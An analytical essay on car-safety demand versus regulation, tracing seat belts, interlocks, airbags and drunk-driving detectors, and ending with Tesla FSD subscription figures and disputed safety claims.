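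Stumpf's *Car Buyers Don't Like Subscriptions* describes carmakers charging monthly fees for driver assistance even though customers are tired of subscriptions. The share of survey respondents willing to pay for connected services fell from 86% in 2024 to 68% in 2025, according to The Autopian, a car website. Most of those services are extras such as in-car Wi-Fi, so the fall is weak evidence about demand for a car that steers itself. Chatbots are a better example of people choosing for themselves, since ChatGPT began as a website that people had to go and find.

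The most useful evidence comes from people who have used a product for a long time and must then decide whether to pay for it. General Motors includes three prepaid years of Super Cruise, its hands-free driver assistance system, with the car. GM says 30% to 40% of customers keep it when those years run out. Among all Super Cruise users, more than half drive with it every week and nearly 85% at least once a month.

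The difference between those figures is large. Many drivers will use driver assistance when it comes with the car, but fewer will pay the going price for it. Some who let it lapse might have kept it at a lower price, so GM's renewal rate doesn't measure how many people like the system. It does show that a substantial minority will pay when they are free to refuse, and that counting everyone who has the system switched on or included in the price would greatly overstate demand. Tesla says it will publish cancellation figures, which would allow a similar test of FSD.

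## Why did car buyers not bring about safer cars themselves?

Drivers now pay $99 a month for a car that steers itself, but safety features have been harder to sell. American carmakers began offering seat belts as an option in 1955, and thirty years later most drivers and passengers in the country still did not wear them.

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is a detailed history of how this happened. The study was funded by IIHS, the insurers' research institute and a leading advocate of airbags. Albaum sat on its board for eighteen years and worked for an insurer that wanted the government to require airbags. He does not claim to be neutral, though he says IIHS never tried to guide his views. The votes and survey counts he reports come mostly from public records and are easier to trust than his judgement of carmakers' motives.

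### Ford tries to sell safety

Ford built the marketing of its 1956 models around safety. It fitted a deep-dish steering wheel and door latches designed to hold in a crash, and offered padded dashboards and seat belts as options. Its television advertisements quoted crash researchers and surgeons. Ford's own survey found that 60% of the public had heard and understood the message, and orders for seat belts far exceeded the company's plans. But Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, far outsold Ford early in the model year. Ford quietly switched its advertising to other themes, and many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell.

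The sales figures can't show that buyers didn't want safety. People choose a car for its price, looks and power as well as its safety, so Chevrolet's lead shows at most that a safety campaign could not make up for whatever else buyers preferred about a Chevrolet. To measure the campaign's effect, Ford needed to know how many cars it would have sold without it, and some Ford executives thought the number would have been even lower. The demand for seat belts was better evidence, because it showed what people did when a carmaker offered them a safety feature and explained it, and it suggested that buyers did want safety.

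Even if carmakers were wrong to believe that buyers would not choose safer cars, the belief mattered because carmakers who held it gave buyers little chance to show otherwise. Between 1951 and 1961 the insurer Liberty Mutual financed two prototype cars designed so that occupants could survive crashes at 40 to 50 miles per hour, but manufacturers ignored or mocked them. Front lap belts became standard equipment in 1964, but only after New York had passed a law on belts and carmakers had responded by fitting anchorages for them in every 1962 model.

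### The second collision and the 1966 Act

Most safety campaigners of the time also paid little attention to the car. They believed that drivers caused accidents and that better driving would prevent them. Doctors who studied the injured disagreed. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to understand how, led crash research at Cornell's medical school. Cornell helped the Indiana State Police collect crash data, and their 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the car. Most of those who died inside the car had hit the doors, the steering assembly or the windshield.

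In a crash, the car hits something and, a moment later, the occupant hits the car. William Haddon and James Goddard, two public health doctors, called the occupant's impact the "second collision". Even if the driver is to blame for the first collision, the carmaker can make the second less deadly. Haddon and Goddard preferred protection that works without any effort by the person it protects, and Haddon compared it with pasteurising milk. They wrote that the introduction of such features "should not be made dependent upon public demand".

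Politicians took up the idea as road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. In Senate hearings in 1965, Robert Kennedy asked GM's leaders how much they had spent on safety research the year before. They said $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion, though GM later insisted it had spent $193 million. Later that year Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped the senators prepare, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which explained the second collision to a wide public. GM then hired private detectives to investigate him. After GM's president admitted this and apologised before a Senate subcommittee, the carmakers had little hope of stopping a law. Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966.

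Before the Act, a safety feature usually reached the road only if a carmaker expected it to sell or a state required it. The Act told the government to issue standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and set objective tests. Buyer demand was not one of the criteria. The House committee took "practicable" to include economic factors, but the Senate committee wanted safety to be the overriding concern. The senators said they could not judge whether the industry was right that safety did not sell, but they objected that this belief had left safety engineering underfunded. They also said that the individual buyer "is incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars".

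In a Gallup poll in April 1965, 55% of people wanted a law requiring seat belts in new cars and 15% opposed one. But supporting such a law is easier than buckling up on every trip, and the Act gave the federal government no direct power over how people behaved in the car. A companion law left that to the states.

### Belts that people did not wear

The first federal standards required lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of new cars and lap belts in all other seats. About a third of motorists with lap belts said they wore them, but observers found that about a fifth did. In a later IIHS study of more than 4,000 drivers of 1968 to 1971 cars, 16% of drivers in large metropolitan areas and 9% in small cities wore lap belts.

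The belts worked. Volvo studied 28,000 Swedish crashes and found no deaths among people wearing its three-point belts at speeds under 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people died at speeds as low as 12. Researchers in North Carolina found 43% fewer serious and fatal injuries among people wearing lap belts. Like early airbag owners, belt wearers were probably more careful to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

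Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, considered poor information and harm to others as two possible market failures behind low seat belt use. A rough calculation suggests that information, or the way people think about small risks, matters a good deal. At the 2024 death rate, a 10-mile trip carries a risk of death of about 1 in 8 million. A lap and shoulder belt cuts a car occupant's risk by about 45%. At $10 million per statistical life, the belt is worth about 50 cents a trip, a very good return on a few seconds' work. Roads in the 1960s were several times deadlier per mile, so belts should have been worth even more then, though a driver who skipped the belt still almost always arrived unharmed.

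Efforts to persuade drivers to wear seat belts had little effect. In 1972 IIHS showed seat belt advertisements in prime time to half of 13,000 cable television subscribers in one city and found no significant difference in belt use. New cars that year had a warning light and a buzzer that sounded for a minute. Drivers of these cars wore belts 18% of the time, compared with 16% in cars without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

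### The car that would not start

In 1971 Ford promoted a more forceful device, the ignition interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the people in the front seats have fastened their belts.

The interlock was also a way to delay a requirement NHTSA was about to impose for protection that worked without the occupant's help, which at the time mostly meant airbags. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon in April 1971, and Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president had ordered him to have the airbag rules stopped. That October NHTSA announced that it would delay the requirement to August 1975 and let carmakers fit interlocks in the meantime. No research existed on whether interlocks worked. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House had suggested the interlock, and thinks it emerged from the bargaining over the delay.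 GM and Chrysler opposed the interlock because they feared it would be unreliable.

Seat belt interlocks arrived with the 1974 models and raised belt use more than any earlier US measure. IIHS observers found 53% of drivers in interlock cars wearing at least a lap belt, compared with 27% in cars with the buzzer, and 44% wearing both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8%. GM and Ford found even higher belt use among their own customers. But these counts were early, and many owners soon disabled the interlock, often with a mechanic's help.

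Owners complained at once. By 19 October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters, and over 98% of them opposed the interlock. Car dealers said it cost them sales, and newspapers reported that faulty interlocks had left people stranded. But people who write to a regulator are seldom typical. In an IIHS survey of owners of 1974 cars, "at least 29 per cent" listed the interlock among the features they liked least, which is a large share but far smaller than the share of letter writers who opposed it.

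The House voted 339 to 49 in August 1974 to forbid an interlock requirement, and the Senate voted 64 to 21 against it the next month. Members cited stranded motorists and individual liberty. The ban, which President Gerald Ford signed in late October, gave the Department of Transportation 120 days to withdraw the interlock and the continuous buzzer. Later that year Congress also abolished a grant for states that passed laws requiring people to wear belts. NHTSA's administrator at the time, James Gregory, later said he thought the interlock had saved lives.

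According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, for 38 years NHTSA could neither require nor allow carmakers to meet a safety standard with a seat-belt interlock or a belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Congress relaxed the law in 2012, and since that October NHTSA may accept interlocks and longer warnings, but it still may not require an interlock.

Carmakers chose to go well beyond the eight seconds the law required. In about 93% of 2022 models, the audible warning for the front seats lasts at least 90 seconds, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems*. The agency infers that buyers accept reminders far longer than the legal minimum. The market has done less for the back seat, where only about 47% of 2022 models had a warning. Adding one costs about $20 a car. NHTSA estimated that requiring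 rear warnings would bring benefits of $358 million to $538 million a year, against costs of $166 million, assuming they raised rear belt use by 3 to 5 percentage points among people aged 11 and over. It therefore ordered carmakers to fit them, along with longer warnings in front. In April 2026 NHTSA delayed the compliance dates. The new date is September 2028, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks regulations.

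### Laws that made people buckle up

Laws requiring seat belt use got most people to wear belts, which advertisements and buzzers had not done. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first such law in December 1970, with a fine of 20 Australian dollars. Belt use rose to 75% in metropolitan areas and 64% in the country. In the first nine months, deaths among car occupants fell by 24% in metropolitan areas and 13% in rural areas from the same months a year earlier. A one-year fall can be partly luck, but New South Wales had a similar result, with occupant deaths in 1972 about 25% below the ten-year trend.

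American legislators were slow to require people to wear seat belts. At least twelve state legislatures considered such a law in 1972, but none passed one. New York became the first state to pass one in 1984.

| Year | Belt use | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 14% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1987 | 42% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1991 | 51% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 2000 | 71% | Front-seat occupants nationwide |
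| 2012 | 86% | Front-seat occupants nationwide |
| 2025 | 91% | Front-seat occupants nationwide |

The laws may not explain all of the rise in seat belt use. Some cars of the late 1980s had belts that closed around the occupant automatically, and Albaum knew of no objective analysis that separated their effect from that of the laws. But Canada had reached 92% belt use by 1994 through tougher enforcement, without relying on automatic belts, and belt use in Victoria rose within months of its law.

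Enforcement also seems to matter in the United States. In 35 states and the District of Columbia, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Belt use in 2025 averaged 91.9% there and 88.7% elsewhere, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The difference is modest, and the margins of error overlap. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults.

In daytime surveys, about 9% of front-seat occupants now don't wear belts, but the National Safety Council puts unbelted people at 48.4% of occupant deaths in 2024. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and unbelted people were otherwise like everyone else, their share would be about 15%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Unbelted people may also drive faster or drink more, and the surveys don't cover nighttime, when fewer people may wear belts. A seat belt law probably persuades the more careful people first, so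 it should save fewer lives at the start than engineers would predict from how belts perform in a crash.

### Do drivers use up the added safety?

The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the standards had saved lives on balance. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he noted that engineering studies implied road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required devices. But when he used data from before regulation to estimate what the death rate would have been without it, his estimate was about the same as the actual rate.

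Peltzman's explanation was offsetting behaviour, in which drivers take more risks, such as driving faster, when a crash is less likely to kill them. Winston and colleagues later inferred the same response to airbags and antilock brakes, though on shaky evidence. Suppose a device cuts the chance that a crash kills the driver by 20%. If drivers then have 25% more crashes, their death rate returns to where it started (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Pedestrians are worse off, because they face 25% more crashes and the device does not protect them. Peltzman's figures over time suggested that fewer occupants and more pedestrians had died, but his comparison between states did not.

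His conclusion depends heavily on the forecast. Deaths had already risen by nearly 40% between 1961 and 1966, before the federal standards took effect, so a forecast for the following years could easily be wrong by as much as the 20% he was looking for. Drivers also can respond only to protection they notice. Few owners think about how their steering column will crumple, and drivers who leave their belts unfastened don't feel safer because of them.

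Later researchers had better data, because states passed their belt laws in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and deaths across the states over time. They found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. The reduction was considerably smaller than NHTSA had estimated, as one would expect if the most careful people buckled up first.

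Pedestrian deaths provide another check, since belts can't protect pedestrians and any rise in careless driving should harm them. A 2007 analysis of American deaths from 1985 to 2002 found that higher belt use was associated with fewer pedestrian deaths. Belts alone are unlikely to have caused that fall, and states that enforced belt laws may have improved road safety in other ways too. Even so, the result is evidence against a large offset.

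It is plausible that drivers offset part of the benefit of seat belts by driving less carefully. In one experiment, people who first drove go-karts without a belt went faster once they had put one on. In another study, habitual non-wearers who buckled up on a motorway drove faster and followed other cars more closely. Both groups had just gone from no belt to a belt, when they would notice the change most, and they may later have gone back to driving as they had before. On the whole, the evidence supports Peltzman's claim that some drivers take more risks when they are better protected, but not his claim that this cancels out the benefit.

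### A new lock on the ignition

In 2021 Congress again ordered a device that could stop a car from being driven. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act told NHTSA to require every new passenger vehicle to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must work without any action by the driver, the approach Haddon favored. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all road deaths.

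Buyers are unlikely to create a market for a device that prevents drunk driving. The people whose cars most need it have the least reason to pay for it, and many of the people it would save are in other cars or on foot. Supporters such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving think it could become as transformative as airbags, according to The Dallas Express' *Is a Vehicle Kill Switch Coming*.

NHTSA had to issue the rule by 15 November 2024 and missed the deadline, though the law allows an extension of up to three years. *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (2025), from two of the mandate's supporters in Congress, pressed the agency to act. In its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA said it remained committed to a rule but gave no date. It knew of no system on sale that could detect a drunk driver both passively and accurately.

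The main difficulty with drunk-driving detectors is false alarms. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year. That looks too low, because one error per thousand trips would be about 227 million, or roughly one a year for each driver in the country. Americans drove drunk an estimated 127 million times in 2020, so a detector that caught every drunk driver and wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand would stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. In 1974, drivers could usually start a car with a seat belt interlock by buckling up, but a sober driver wrongly flagged as drunk has no such remedy.

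Opponents call the device a "kill switch". Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026) reports objections including surveillance, false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency. The fear of remote control has little basis, because the law describes a system that acts on what it detects about the driver. A safety expert at Consumer Reports also says that no government-controlled switch exists and that 2027 models will have no mandatory drunk-driving detector. The worry about false alarms is much better founded, and NHTSA lists privacy among the problems it has yet to solve.

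On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule. A bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee when CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* appeared, and NHTSA had set no timeline for a final rule. The vote is weak evidence of how the public would react to the device, because no one yet owns a car with the required detector, whereas in 1974 members of Congress had heard from owners whose cars would not start.

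IIHS is trying to give carmakers a commercial reason to act sooner. By 2030 it will count features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, towards its top safety award. NHTSA is considering telling car shoppers which models have impaired-driving technology.

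## What does the airbag show about demand and mandates?

American regulators took up the airbag as soon as it looked workable because it inflates automatically in a crash, whereas a seat belt protects only people who fasten it. They then argued with carmakers for more than twenty years. By the time Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, carmakers were already fitting them because customers wanted them.

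### Rules without buyers

In July 1969 the federal government said it was considering a rule on "inflatable occupant restraint systems", to take effect by January 1972. A fuller proposal in May 1970 would have required carmakers to give people in every seat passive protection, which needs no action by the occupant, in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. Any device that passed the test would qualify, but the airbag was the obvious candidate. Douglas Toms, who ran the safety agency, opposed a trial of airbags as an optional extra because Ford's experience in 1956 made him fear the public would not buy them.

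In 1970 GM told the government that it would fit airbags to all its cars by 1975. Three years later it cut its plan for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million airbag cars to 150,000, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982), a chapter of a background paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. GM blamed tooling problems and the way the government set standards. It built about 10,000 of the cars, all large models, between 1974 and 1976, then stopped and blamed weak demand. GM officials have acknowledged that the company's failure to promote airbags was part of the reason.

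GM's market research suggests that price mattered too. In 1975 its researchers telephoned 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles. About two-thirds were at least somewhat aware of the airbag option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. Only 1% had a great deal of interest in an airbag at $300, but about a third did at $100. Albaum reports that GM said it was already losing $250 on each system it sold. The oil crisis had also cut sales of the large cars that offered airbags.

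Airbags needed mass production to reach a low price, but mass production itself required either a low price or a mandate. Allied Chemical, a supplier, told NHTSA it did not expect to make airbag equipment on any meaningful scale until a federal rule produced large orders. In a master's thesis, *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, Abeles (2004) found that costs fell dramatically once production grew. The finding suited the thesis's sponsor, a California air regulator that was preparing new rules for carmakers, but mass production would be expected to lower unit costs.

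In the last months of the Ford administration, Transportation Secretary William Coleman agreed with the carmakers on a large trial sale of cars with airbags, which would have been a proper market test. The Carter administration proposed a mandate soon afterwards, which triggered an escape clause in the agreement, and the trial never took place.

The Reagan administration repealed the mandate in 1981, before it had taken effect. Raymond Peck, who ran NHTSA, argued that carmakers would comply by fitting automatic belts and that owners would detach them. State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the repeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it was arbitrary and capricious, partly because NHTSA had not seriously considered requiring airbags alone.

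### How airbags came to sell

In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule that phased in passive protection for all cars by the 1990 model year. The rule would lapse if state seat belt laws that met federal criteria covered enough Americans. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws, which helps explain why so many states followed New York in passing them. But most of the laws did not meet the criteria, and the rule took full effect.

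Most carmakers planned to comply with the mandate by installing automatic belts. Ford also offered a driver's airbag on two family cars for a little over $800, but it had sold only 749 by February 1987. It then temporarily cut the price to $295.

Carmakers knew how to build driver's airbags, but Ford had not solved the problems with passenger airbags, especially the danger to children sitting too close. It asked NHTSA to accept a driver's airbag plus an ordinary passenger belt as full compliance for longer than planned. IIHS backed the request, and in 1987 NHTSA agreed to let carmakers comply this way until September 1993.

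Chrysler announced in May 1988 that it would make driver's airbags standard. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought airbags when he was president of Ford. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away, and Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. Driver's airbags were in 27% of new cars in the 1990 model year and in 91% of car models in 1994. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars and light trucks by the 1999 model year.

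GM predicted in 1975 that airbags would add $218 to the price of a car, cut sales by 5% and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. Abeles found that the effect on sales across the industry was negligible.

### Buyers or regulators?

In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) attribute the spread of airbags to consumer demand. They concluded that people became willing to pay more for airbags as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends, and that carmakers met the demand. In their view, the market had generally worked efficiently, which cast doubt on the value of safety regulation.

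Albaum credits both buyers and regulators, drawing on federal records, IIHS's newsletter and interviews with more than thirty regulators, executives and campaigners. He thinks airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. Peck used federal contracts to keep a few suppliers in business even as he repealed the rule. The 1984 rule then required carmakers to spend money on some form of passive protection, so buyers were often choosing between an airbag and an awkward automatic belt rather than between an airbag and a cheaper car.

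Neither account can show how many airbags Americans would have bought without the 1984 rule. Estimates of willingness to pay are based on buyers who shopped while the rule was in force, and the people Albaum interviewed could only guess what they would have done without it.

Europe offers a rough comparison. No European government required airbags, but by 1995 observers expected 40% to 50% of new cars there to have one for the driver. Consumer demand can evidently spread a safety device without a mandate. But Mercedes had sold few airbags in Europe in the early 1980s, and demand rose only after the American experience became widely known. In the United States, side airbags reached about a third of new vehicles by the end of 2002 without a federal requirement, but they too spread after frontal airbags had proved popular.

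Regulation therefore probably put enough airbags on the road for the press to report on, and demand then determined how quickly they spread. If so, Mannering and Winston are right about the 1990s but draw too strong a conclusion about regulation.

The reports that persuaded buyers were also weak safety evidence, because a driver who walks away from a wreck may credit the airbag even if a seat belt would have been enough. In the autumn of 1988, a few months after Chrysler's announcement, NHTSA and an insurers' data institute found that airbags had made no real difference to the cost of injury claims.

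### Crash-test ratings

The senators behind the 1966 safety act said that buyers could not evaluate the safety of competing models. In 1979 NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for new cars, and IIHS began its own series of tests in 1995. Testing every model the same way and publishing the scores lets buyers compare them, and it can reward a carmaker for exceeding the legal minimum.

Brian O'Neill, then president of IIHS, argued that both programmes made buyers more aware of safety. But his institute ran one of them, and greater awareness does not necessarily change what people buy or improve car designs. NHTSA had been publishing results for eight years when Ford was struggling to sell its first few hundred airbag cars, so the ratings had not created much demand for airbags by then.

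Simpler comparisons seem to have had more effect. In 1991 a German car magazine compared crash tests of Mercedes cars with and without a driver's airbag, and European interest in airbags grew. Two years later the Wall Street Journal reported that GM was at a competitive disadvantage because 44% of its car lines lacked dual airbags, compared with 25% at Ford and Chrysler. Shoppers could check for an airbag in a brochure, but they had to interpret a crash-test score.

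A crash-test score also gives little information about the safety of people who differ from the dummy. NHTSA's crash dummies had long represented an average-sized man, and the consequences became clear once airbags were common.

### What the test left out

The first solid studies of airbags in real crashes appeared in October 1991, two months before the president signed the law requiring airbags. IIHS found that driver deaths were 28% lower in frontal crashes, and 19% lower in all crashes, in cars with airbags. The law also covered front passengers, but nobody published an objective evaluation of their airbags until September 1996. IIHS then found 11% fewer passenger deaths overall, but 33% more deaths than expected among children under 10 in frontal crashes.

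By June 1998 NHTSA had confirmed 105 deaths caused by airbags (61 children, 40 drivers and 4 adult passengers), according to the Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags*, a 1998 comment on a proposed federal rule. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved about 3,148 people by then, or 30 for every death, and 72% of those saved had not been wearing seat belts.

The two numbers are of different kinds. Investigators confirmed the deaths one by one, often after low-speed crashes that people would normally survive. The lives saved are a statistical estimate, which depends on how much an airbag is thought to reduce the risk of death. Estimates for airbags used alone have varied a good deal:

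| Source | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|
| GM engineers, 1973 | 18% |
| NHTSA, 1977 | 40% |
| NHTSA, 1984 | 20% to 40% |
| Levitt and Porter, 1999 | 9% |
| NHTSA, 2001 | 14% |

GM had a motive to choose a low figure, and its method was crude. Four engineers judged who would have survived 706 fatal crashes. Even so, GM's estimate was closer to later crash data than NHTSA's early estimates were.

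The federal records Levitt and Porter used include a crash only if somebody died. If an airbag saves the one person who would have been killed, the crash never enters the data and the saved life isn't counted. They therefore looked only at people in crashes where someone in the other vehicle died, because those crashes are recorded whether or not the airbag saved anyone. They estimated that airbags cost $1.6 million per life saved, compared with $30,000 for seat belts. The airbag figure is still well below the $7 million or more that car buyers' own choices implied a life was worth.

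If airbags cut deaths by 14%, then for every 86 people who die in cars with airbags, another 14 survive because of them. If the true figure is 9%, the estimate of lives saved falls by about two-fifths. The ratio in 1998 might have been nearer 18 to 1, which is still strongly in the airbag's favour for the population as a whole.

The deaths resulted largely from the force of the airbags. Federal tests required a car to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash. An unbelted man keeps moving when the car stops, so the airbag has to fill before he reaches the steering wheel or dashboard, and it can inflate at up to 200 mph. Anyone close to the airbag is hit with that force. Rear-facing infant seats put a baby's head next to the airbag, and hard braking before a crash threw unbelted children towards it. Of the 40 drivers killed, 30 were women, and 12 of those women were 5 feet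 2 inches or shorter.

Carmakers and regulators had known about the danger to children for decades. In 1969 GM told a public meeting that an airbag had thrown back a dummy of a six-year-old with lethal force. Ford reported a similar risk to a standing child the next year. Airbag advocates played down the danger. In 1975 IIHS surveyed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found only 123 in positions where an airbag would hit them early. The 1982 background paper for Congress also concluded that the danger to children was not a significant problem, citing the good record of the about 10,000 airbag cars on the road.

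That fleet was far too small to settle the question. In 1997, the worst year, airbags killed 53 people, probably fewer than one for every million cars that had them. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would average a century or more between deaths. Airbags and seating habits were different in the 1970s, but not different enough to make a fleet that small informative.

The Mercatus Center, in a comment that favours leaving more to buyers, blames the federal test for forcing carmakers to build airbags that were too powerful. Evidence from Europe supports this. Many airbags there were 30% to 50% smaller, in countries where most people wore belts, and reviews of small samples of crashes found none of the serious problems seen in the United States. But American carmakers had some choice. Consumer groups wanted airbags that varied their force with the speed of the crash, and NHTSA said its standard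 did not rule them out. The test covered only the protection of an unbelted man, so a carmaker gained little in it by making an airbag gentler for a child.

In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the barrier crash with a sled test, which stops the vehicle quickly without crashing it. Because the stop was gentler, carmakers could reduce the force of airbags by 20% to 35%, and most 1998 models had the weaker airbags. Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 24 in 1999 and 6 in 2002, although more airbags were on the road each year. Parents were also moving children to the back seat and more people were wearing belts, so the redesign doesn't explain the whole decline. A NHTSA report in 1999 found no significant change in overall death rates, which suggests that the extra force did little good.

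In May 2000, NHTSA issued a rule requiring what it called advanced airbags, starting with some 2004 models and covering all new vehicles by 2007. Carmakers had to test with dummies of small women and of children aged one, three and six, as well as average men. They could either prevent the airbag from inflating when someone was at risk or show that it would inflate gently enough. NHTSA also lowered the speed of the test with unbelted dummies from 30 to 25 mph. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a 30 mph crash involves 44% more energy than one at 25 mph.

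### Moving risk onto particular people

Lomasky (1997), a philosopher writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argues in *Sudden Impact* that the airbag mandate is unfair to the people airbags kill. He accepts that airbags save about 24 lives for each one they take, but objects that the deaths fall on people who can be identified in advance, such as infants, the frail and short drivers. By requiring airbags anyway, he argues, the government lengthens some people's lives at the expense of others and treats those it harms as a means to an end.

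One reply is that vaccines also harm some people. The polio vaccine gave a few people polio, yet hardly anyone would have preferred the epidemics. Lomasky answers that nobody could tell beforehand whom the vaccine would harm, so it was a good bet for everyone who received it. But an infant strapped in front of an airbag was less likely to survive than one without an airbag.

His answer depends on whether airbags raise or lower the risk for each group. The 1996 studies support him on young children in the front seat, but the evidence on women drivers points the other way. Researchers at Harvard treated it as established that airbags had saved more women drivers than they had killed, though that does not settle whether the same is true of the shortest women. He goes too far in comparing the mandate to deliberately infecting some people to make a vaccine for others. A child's death is a side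 effect of the force chosen to protect adults, not the means of saving them, although regulators knew there was a risk when they chose that force.

Another reply is that parents can remove the risk by putting children in the back. Lomasky agrees that they should, but points out that some vehicles have no room there and that short drivers have to sit near the wheel. He also finds it inconsistent that the government required airbags because it didn't trust adults to fasten their belts, then relied on the same adults to seat their children correctly.

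Lomasky would have preferred to make airbags optional or, failing that, to let owners switch them off. Making them optional would have protected fewer children than he implies. About 90% of new cars already had dual airbags in the 1995 model year, before the law fully applied, and the passenger airbag didn't endanger the parents who chose those cars. A switch was a better remedy. NHTSA allowed switches for people in four risk groups from January 1998 and had approved about 57,000 requests by late 1999. It knew of only about 11,000 installations, and the number was low partly because dealers feared lawsuits.

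NHTSA accepted much of Lomasky's point when it allowed weaker airbags. It did so even though it thought the change might cause more deaths among unbelted adults than it prevented among children. Ricardo Martinez, who ran the agency, later said "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". The decision also moved risk onto an identifiable group, but most of those adults could protect themselves by wearing a seat belt.

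## How did automated driving spread, and how safe is it?

Driver assistance spread without any law requiring carmakers to offer it. By 2023, systems that steer and control speed were standard or optional on more than half of new model lines in the US, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for IIHS. Many of these systems work mainly on highways and come in a package with other equipment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also drives on city streets and is sold separately, so its sales are a better guide to demand. In January 2026, FSD had nearly twice as many subscribers as GM's Super Cruise, according to *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers* (George, 2026).

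### Who pays for FSD

Tesla first published a count of FSD subscriptions that month because Elon Musk's pay award now depends on the number, as Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time* (2026) explains. The count includes outright buyers as well as monthly subscribers but leaves out free trials, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Tesla has also given the split between buyers and subscribers at three dates, so anyone can estimate how many people pay each month.

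| End of | Active subscriptions | Monthly payers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.8 million | under 0.17 million |
| December 2025 | 1.1 million | 0.33 million |
| June 2026 | 1.48 million | 0.67 million |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | about 0.87 million |

The total roughly doubled in 21 months, while the number of people paying monthly rose at least fivefold. The number of outright buyers changed little in 2026, from about 0.77 million to at most 0.87 million.

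Part of this growth reflects a change in how Tesla sells FSD. It last cost $8,000 to buy outright, and a subscription costs $99 a month, so a subscriber would take almost seven years to spend as much and can cancel at any time. Buyers had to commit thousands of dollars to software that Tesla had yet to finish. More people will risk $99 on it, even if nobody's opinion of the software has changed.

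A rush to buy before Tesla ended one-time sales in February could also have inflated the count, but apparently not by much. Between December and June, outright buyers grew by about 40,000 and monthly payers by about 340,000, judging by the shares that Stumpf reports in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* and the earlier ones. In January, Tesla also temporarily cut the monthly fee to $49 to compensate for removing lane-keeping from new cars, according to BGR's *Tesla Just Paywalled A Standard Feature* (2026). The count does not distinguish people who joined at that price to get lane-keeping back from enthusiasts who pay the full fee.

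Expansion into the EU also contributed to FSD's growth. If its roughly 100,000 users there were all new subscribers, they would account for about a sixth of the growth since December. In mid-year, Tesla also began sending a version of its latest software to older cars in the United States and South Korea, which gave their owners a reason to sign up.

The share of new North American Teslas delivered with a subscription rose from about 55% in the second quarter of 2026 to more than 75% in the third, but it is unclear exactly what these figures include. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, described the first figure as cars with a subscription "enabled" at delivery, and Stumpf could not tell whether that included the free month for new owners. It probably doesn't, or the share would be close to 100%. But buyers who sign up at delivery and cancel before the first payment may still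 count, so the share of new owners who keep paying is probably lower than 75%.

### Is FSD ten times safer?

Tesla's leaders have used safety to sell the software. In July 2025 Taneja told investors that FSD made a car ten times safer and that this would drive sales. He also pitched its convenience, comparing the monthly fee to hiring a chauffeur for about $3.33 a day. That November Musk told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics. Six months later Tesla still had not allowed it.

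Reuters examined those statistics in May 2026 and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten said it amounted to misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

The reporters also interviewed nine former data labellers, who had annotated video from Tesla's cars to train the software. Seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their view deserves less weight than the researchers' because people who review a system's mistakes all day will see many of them, even if they are rare per mile. Reuters did not see the footage either.

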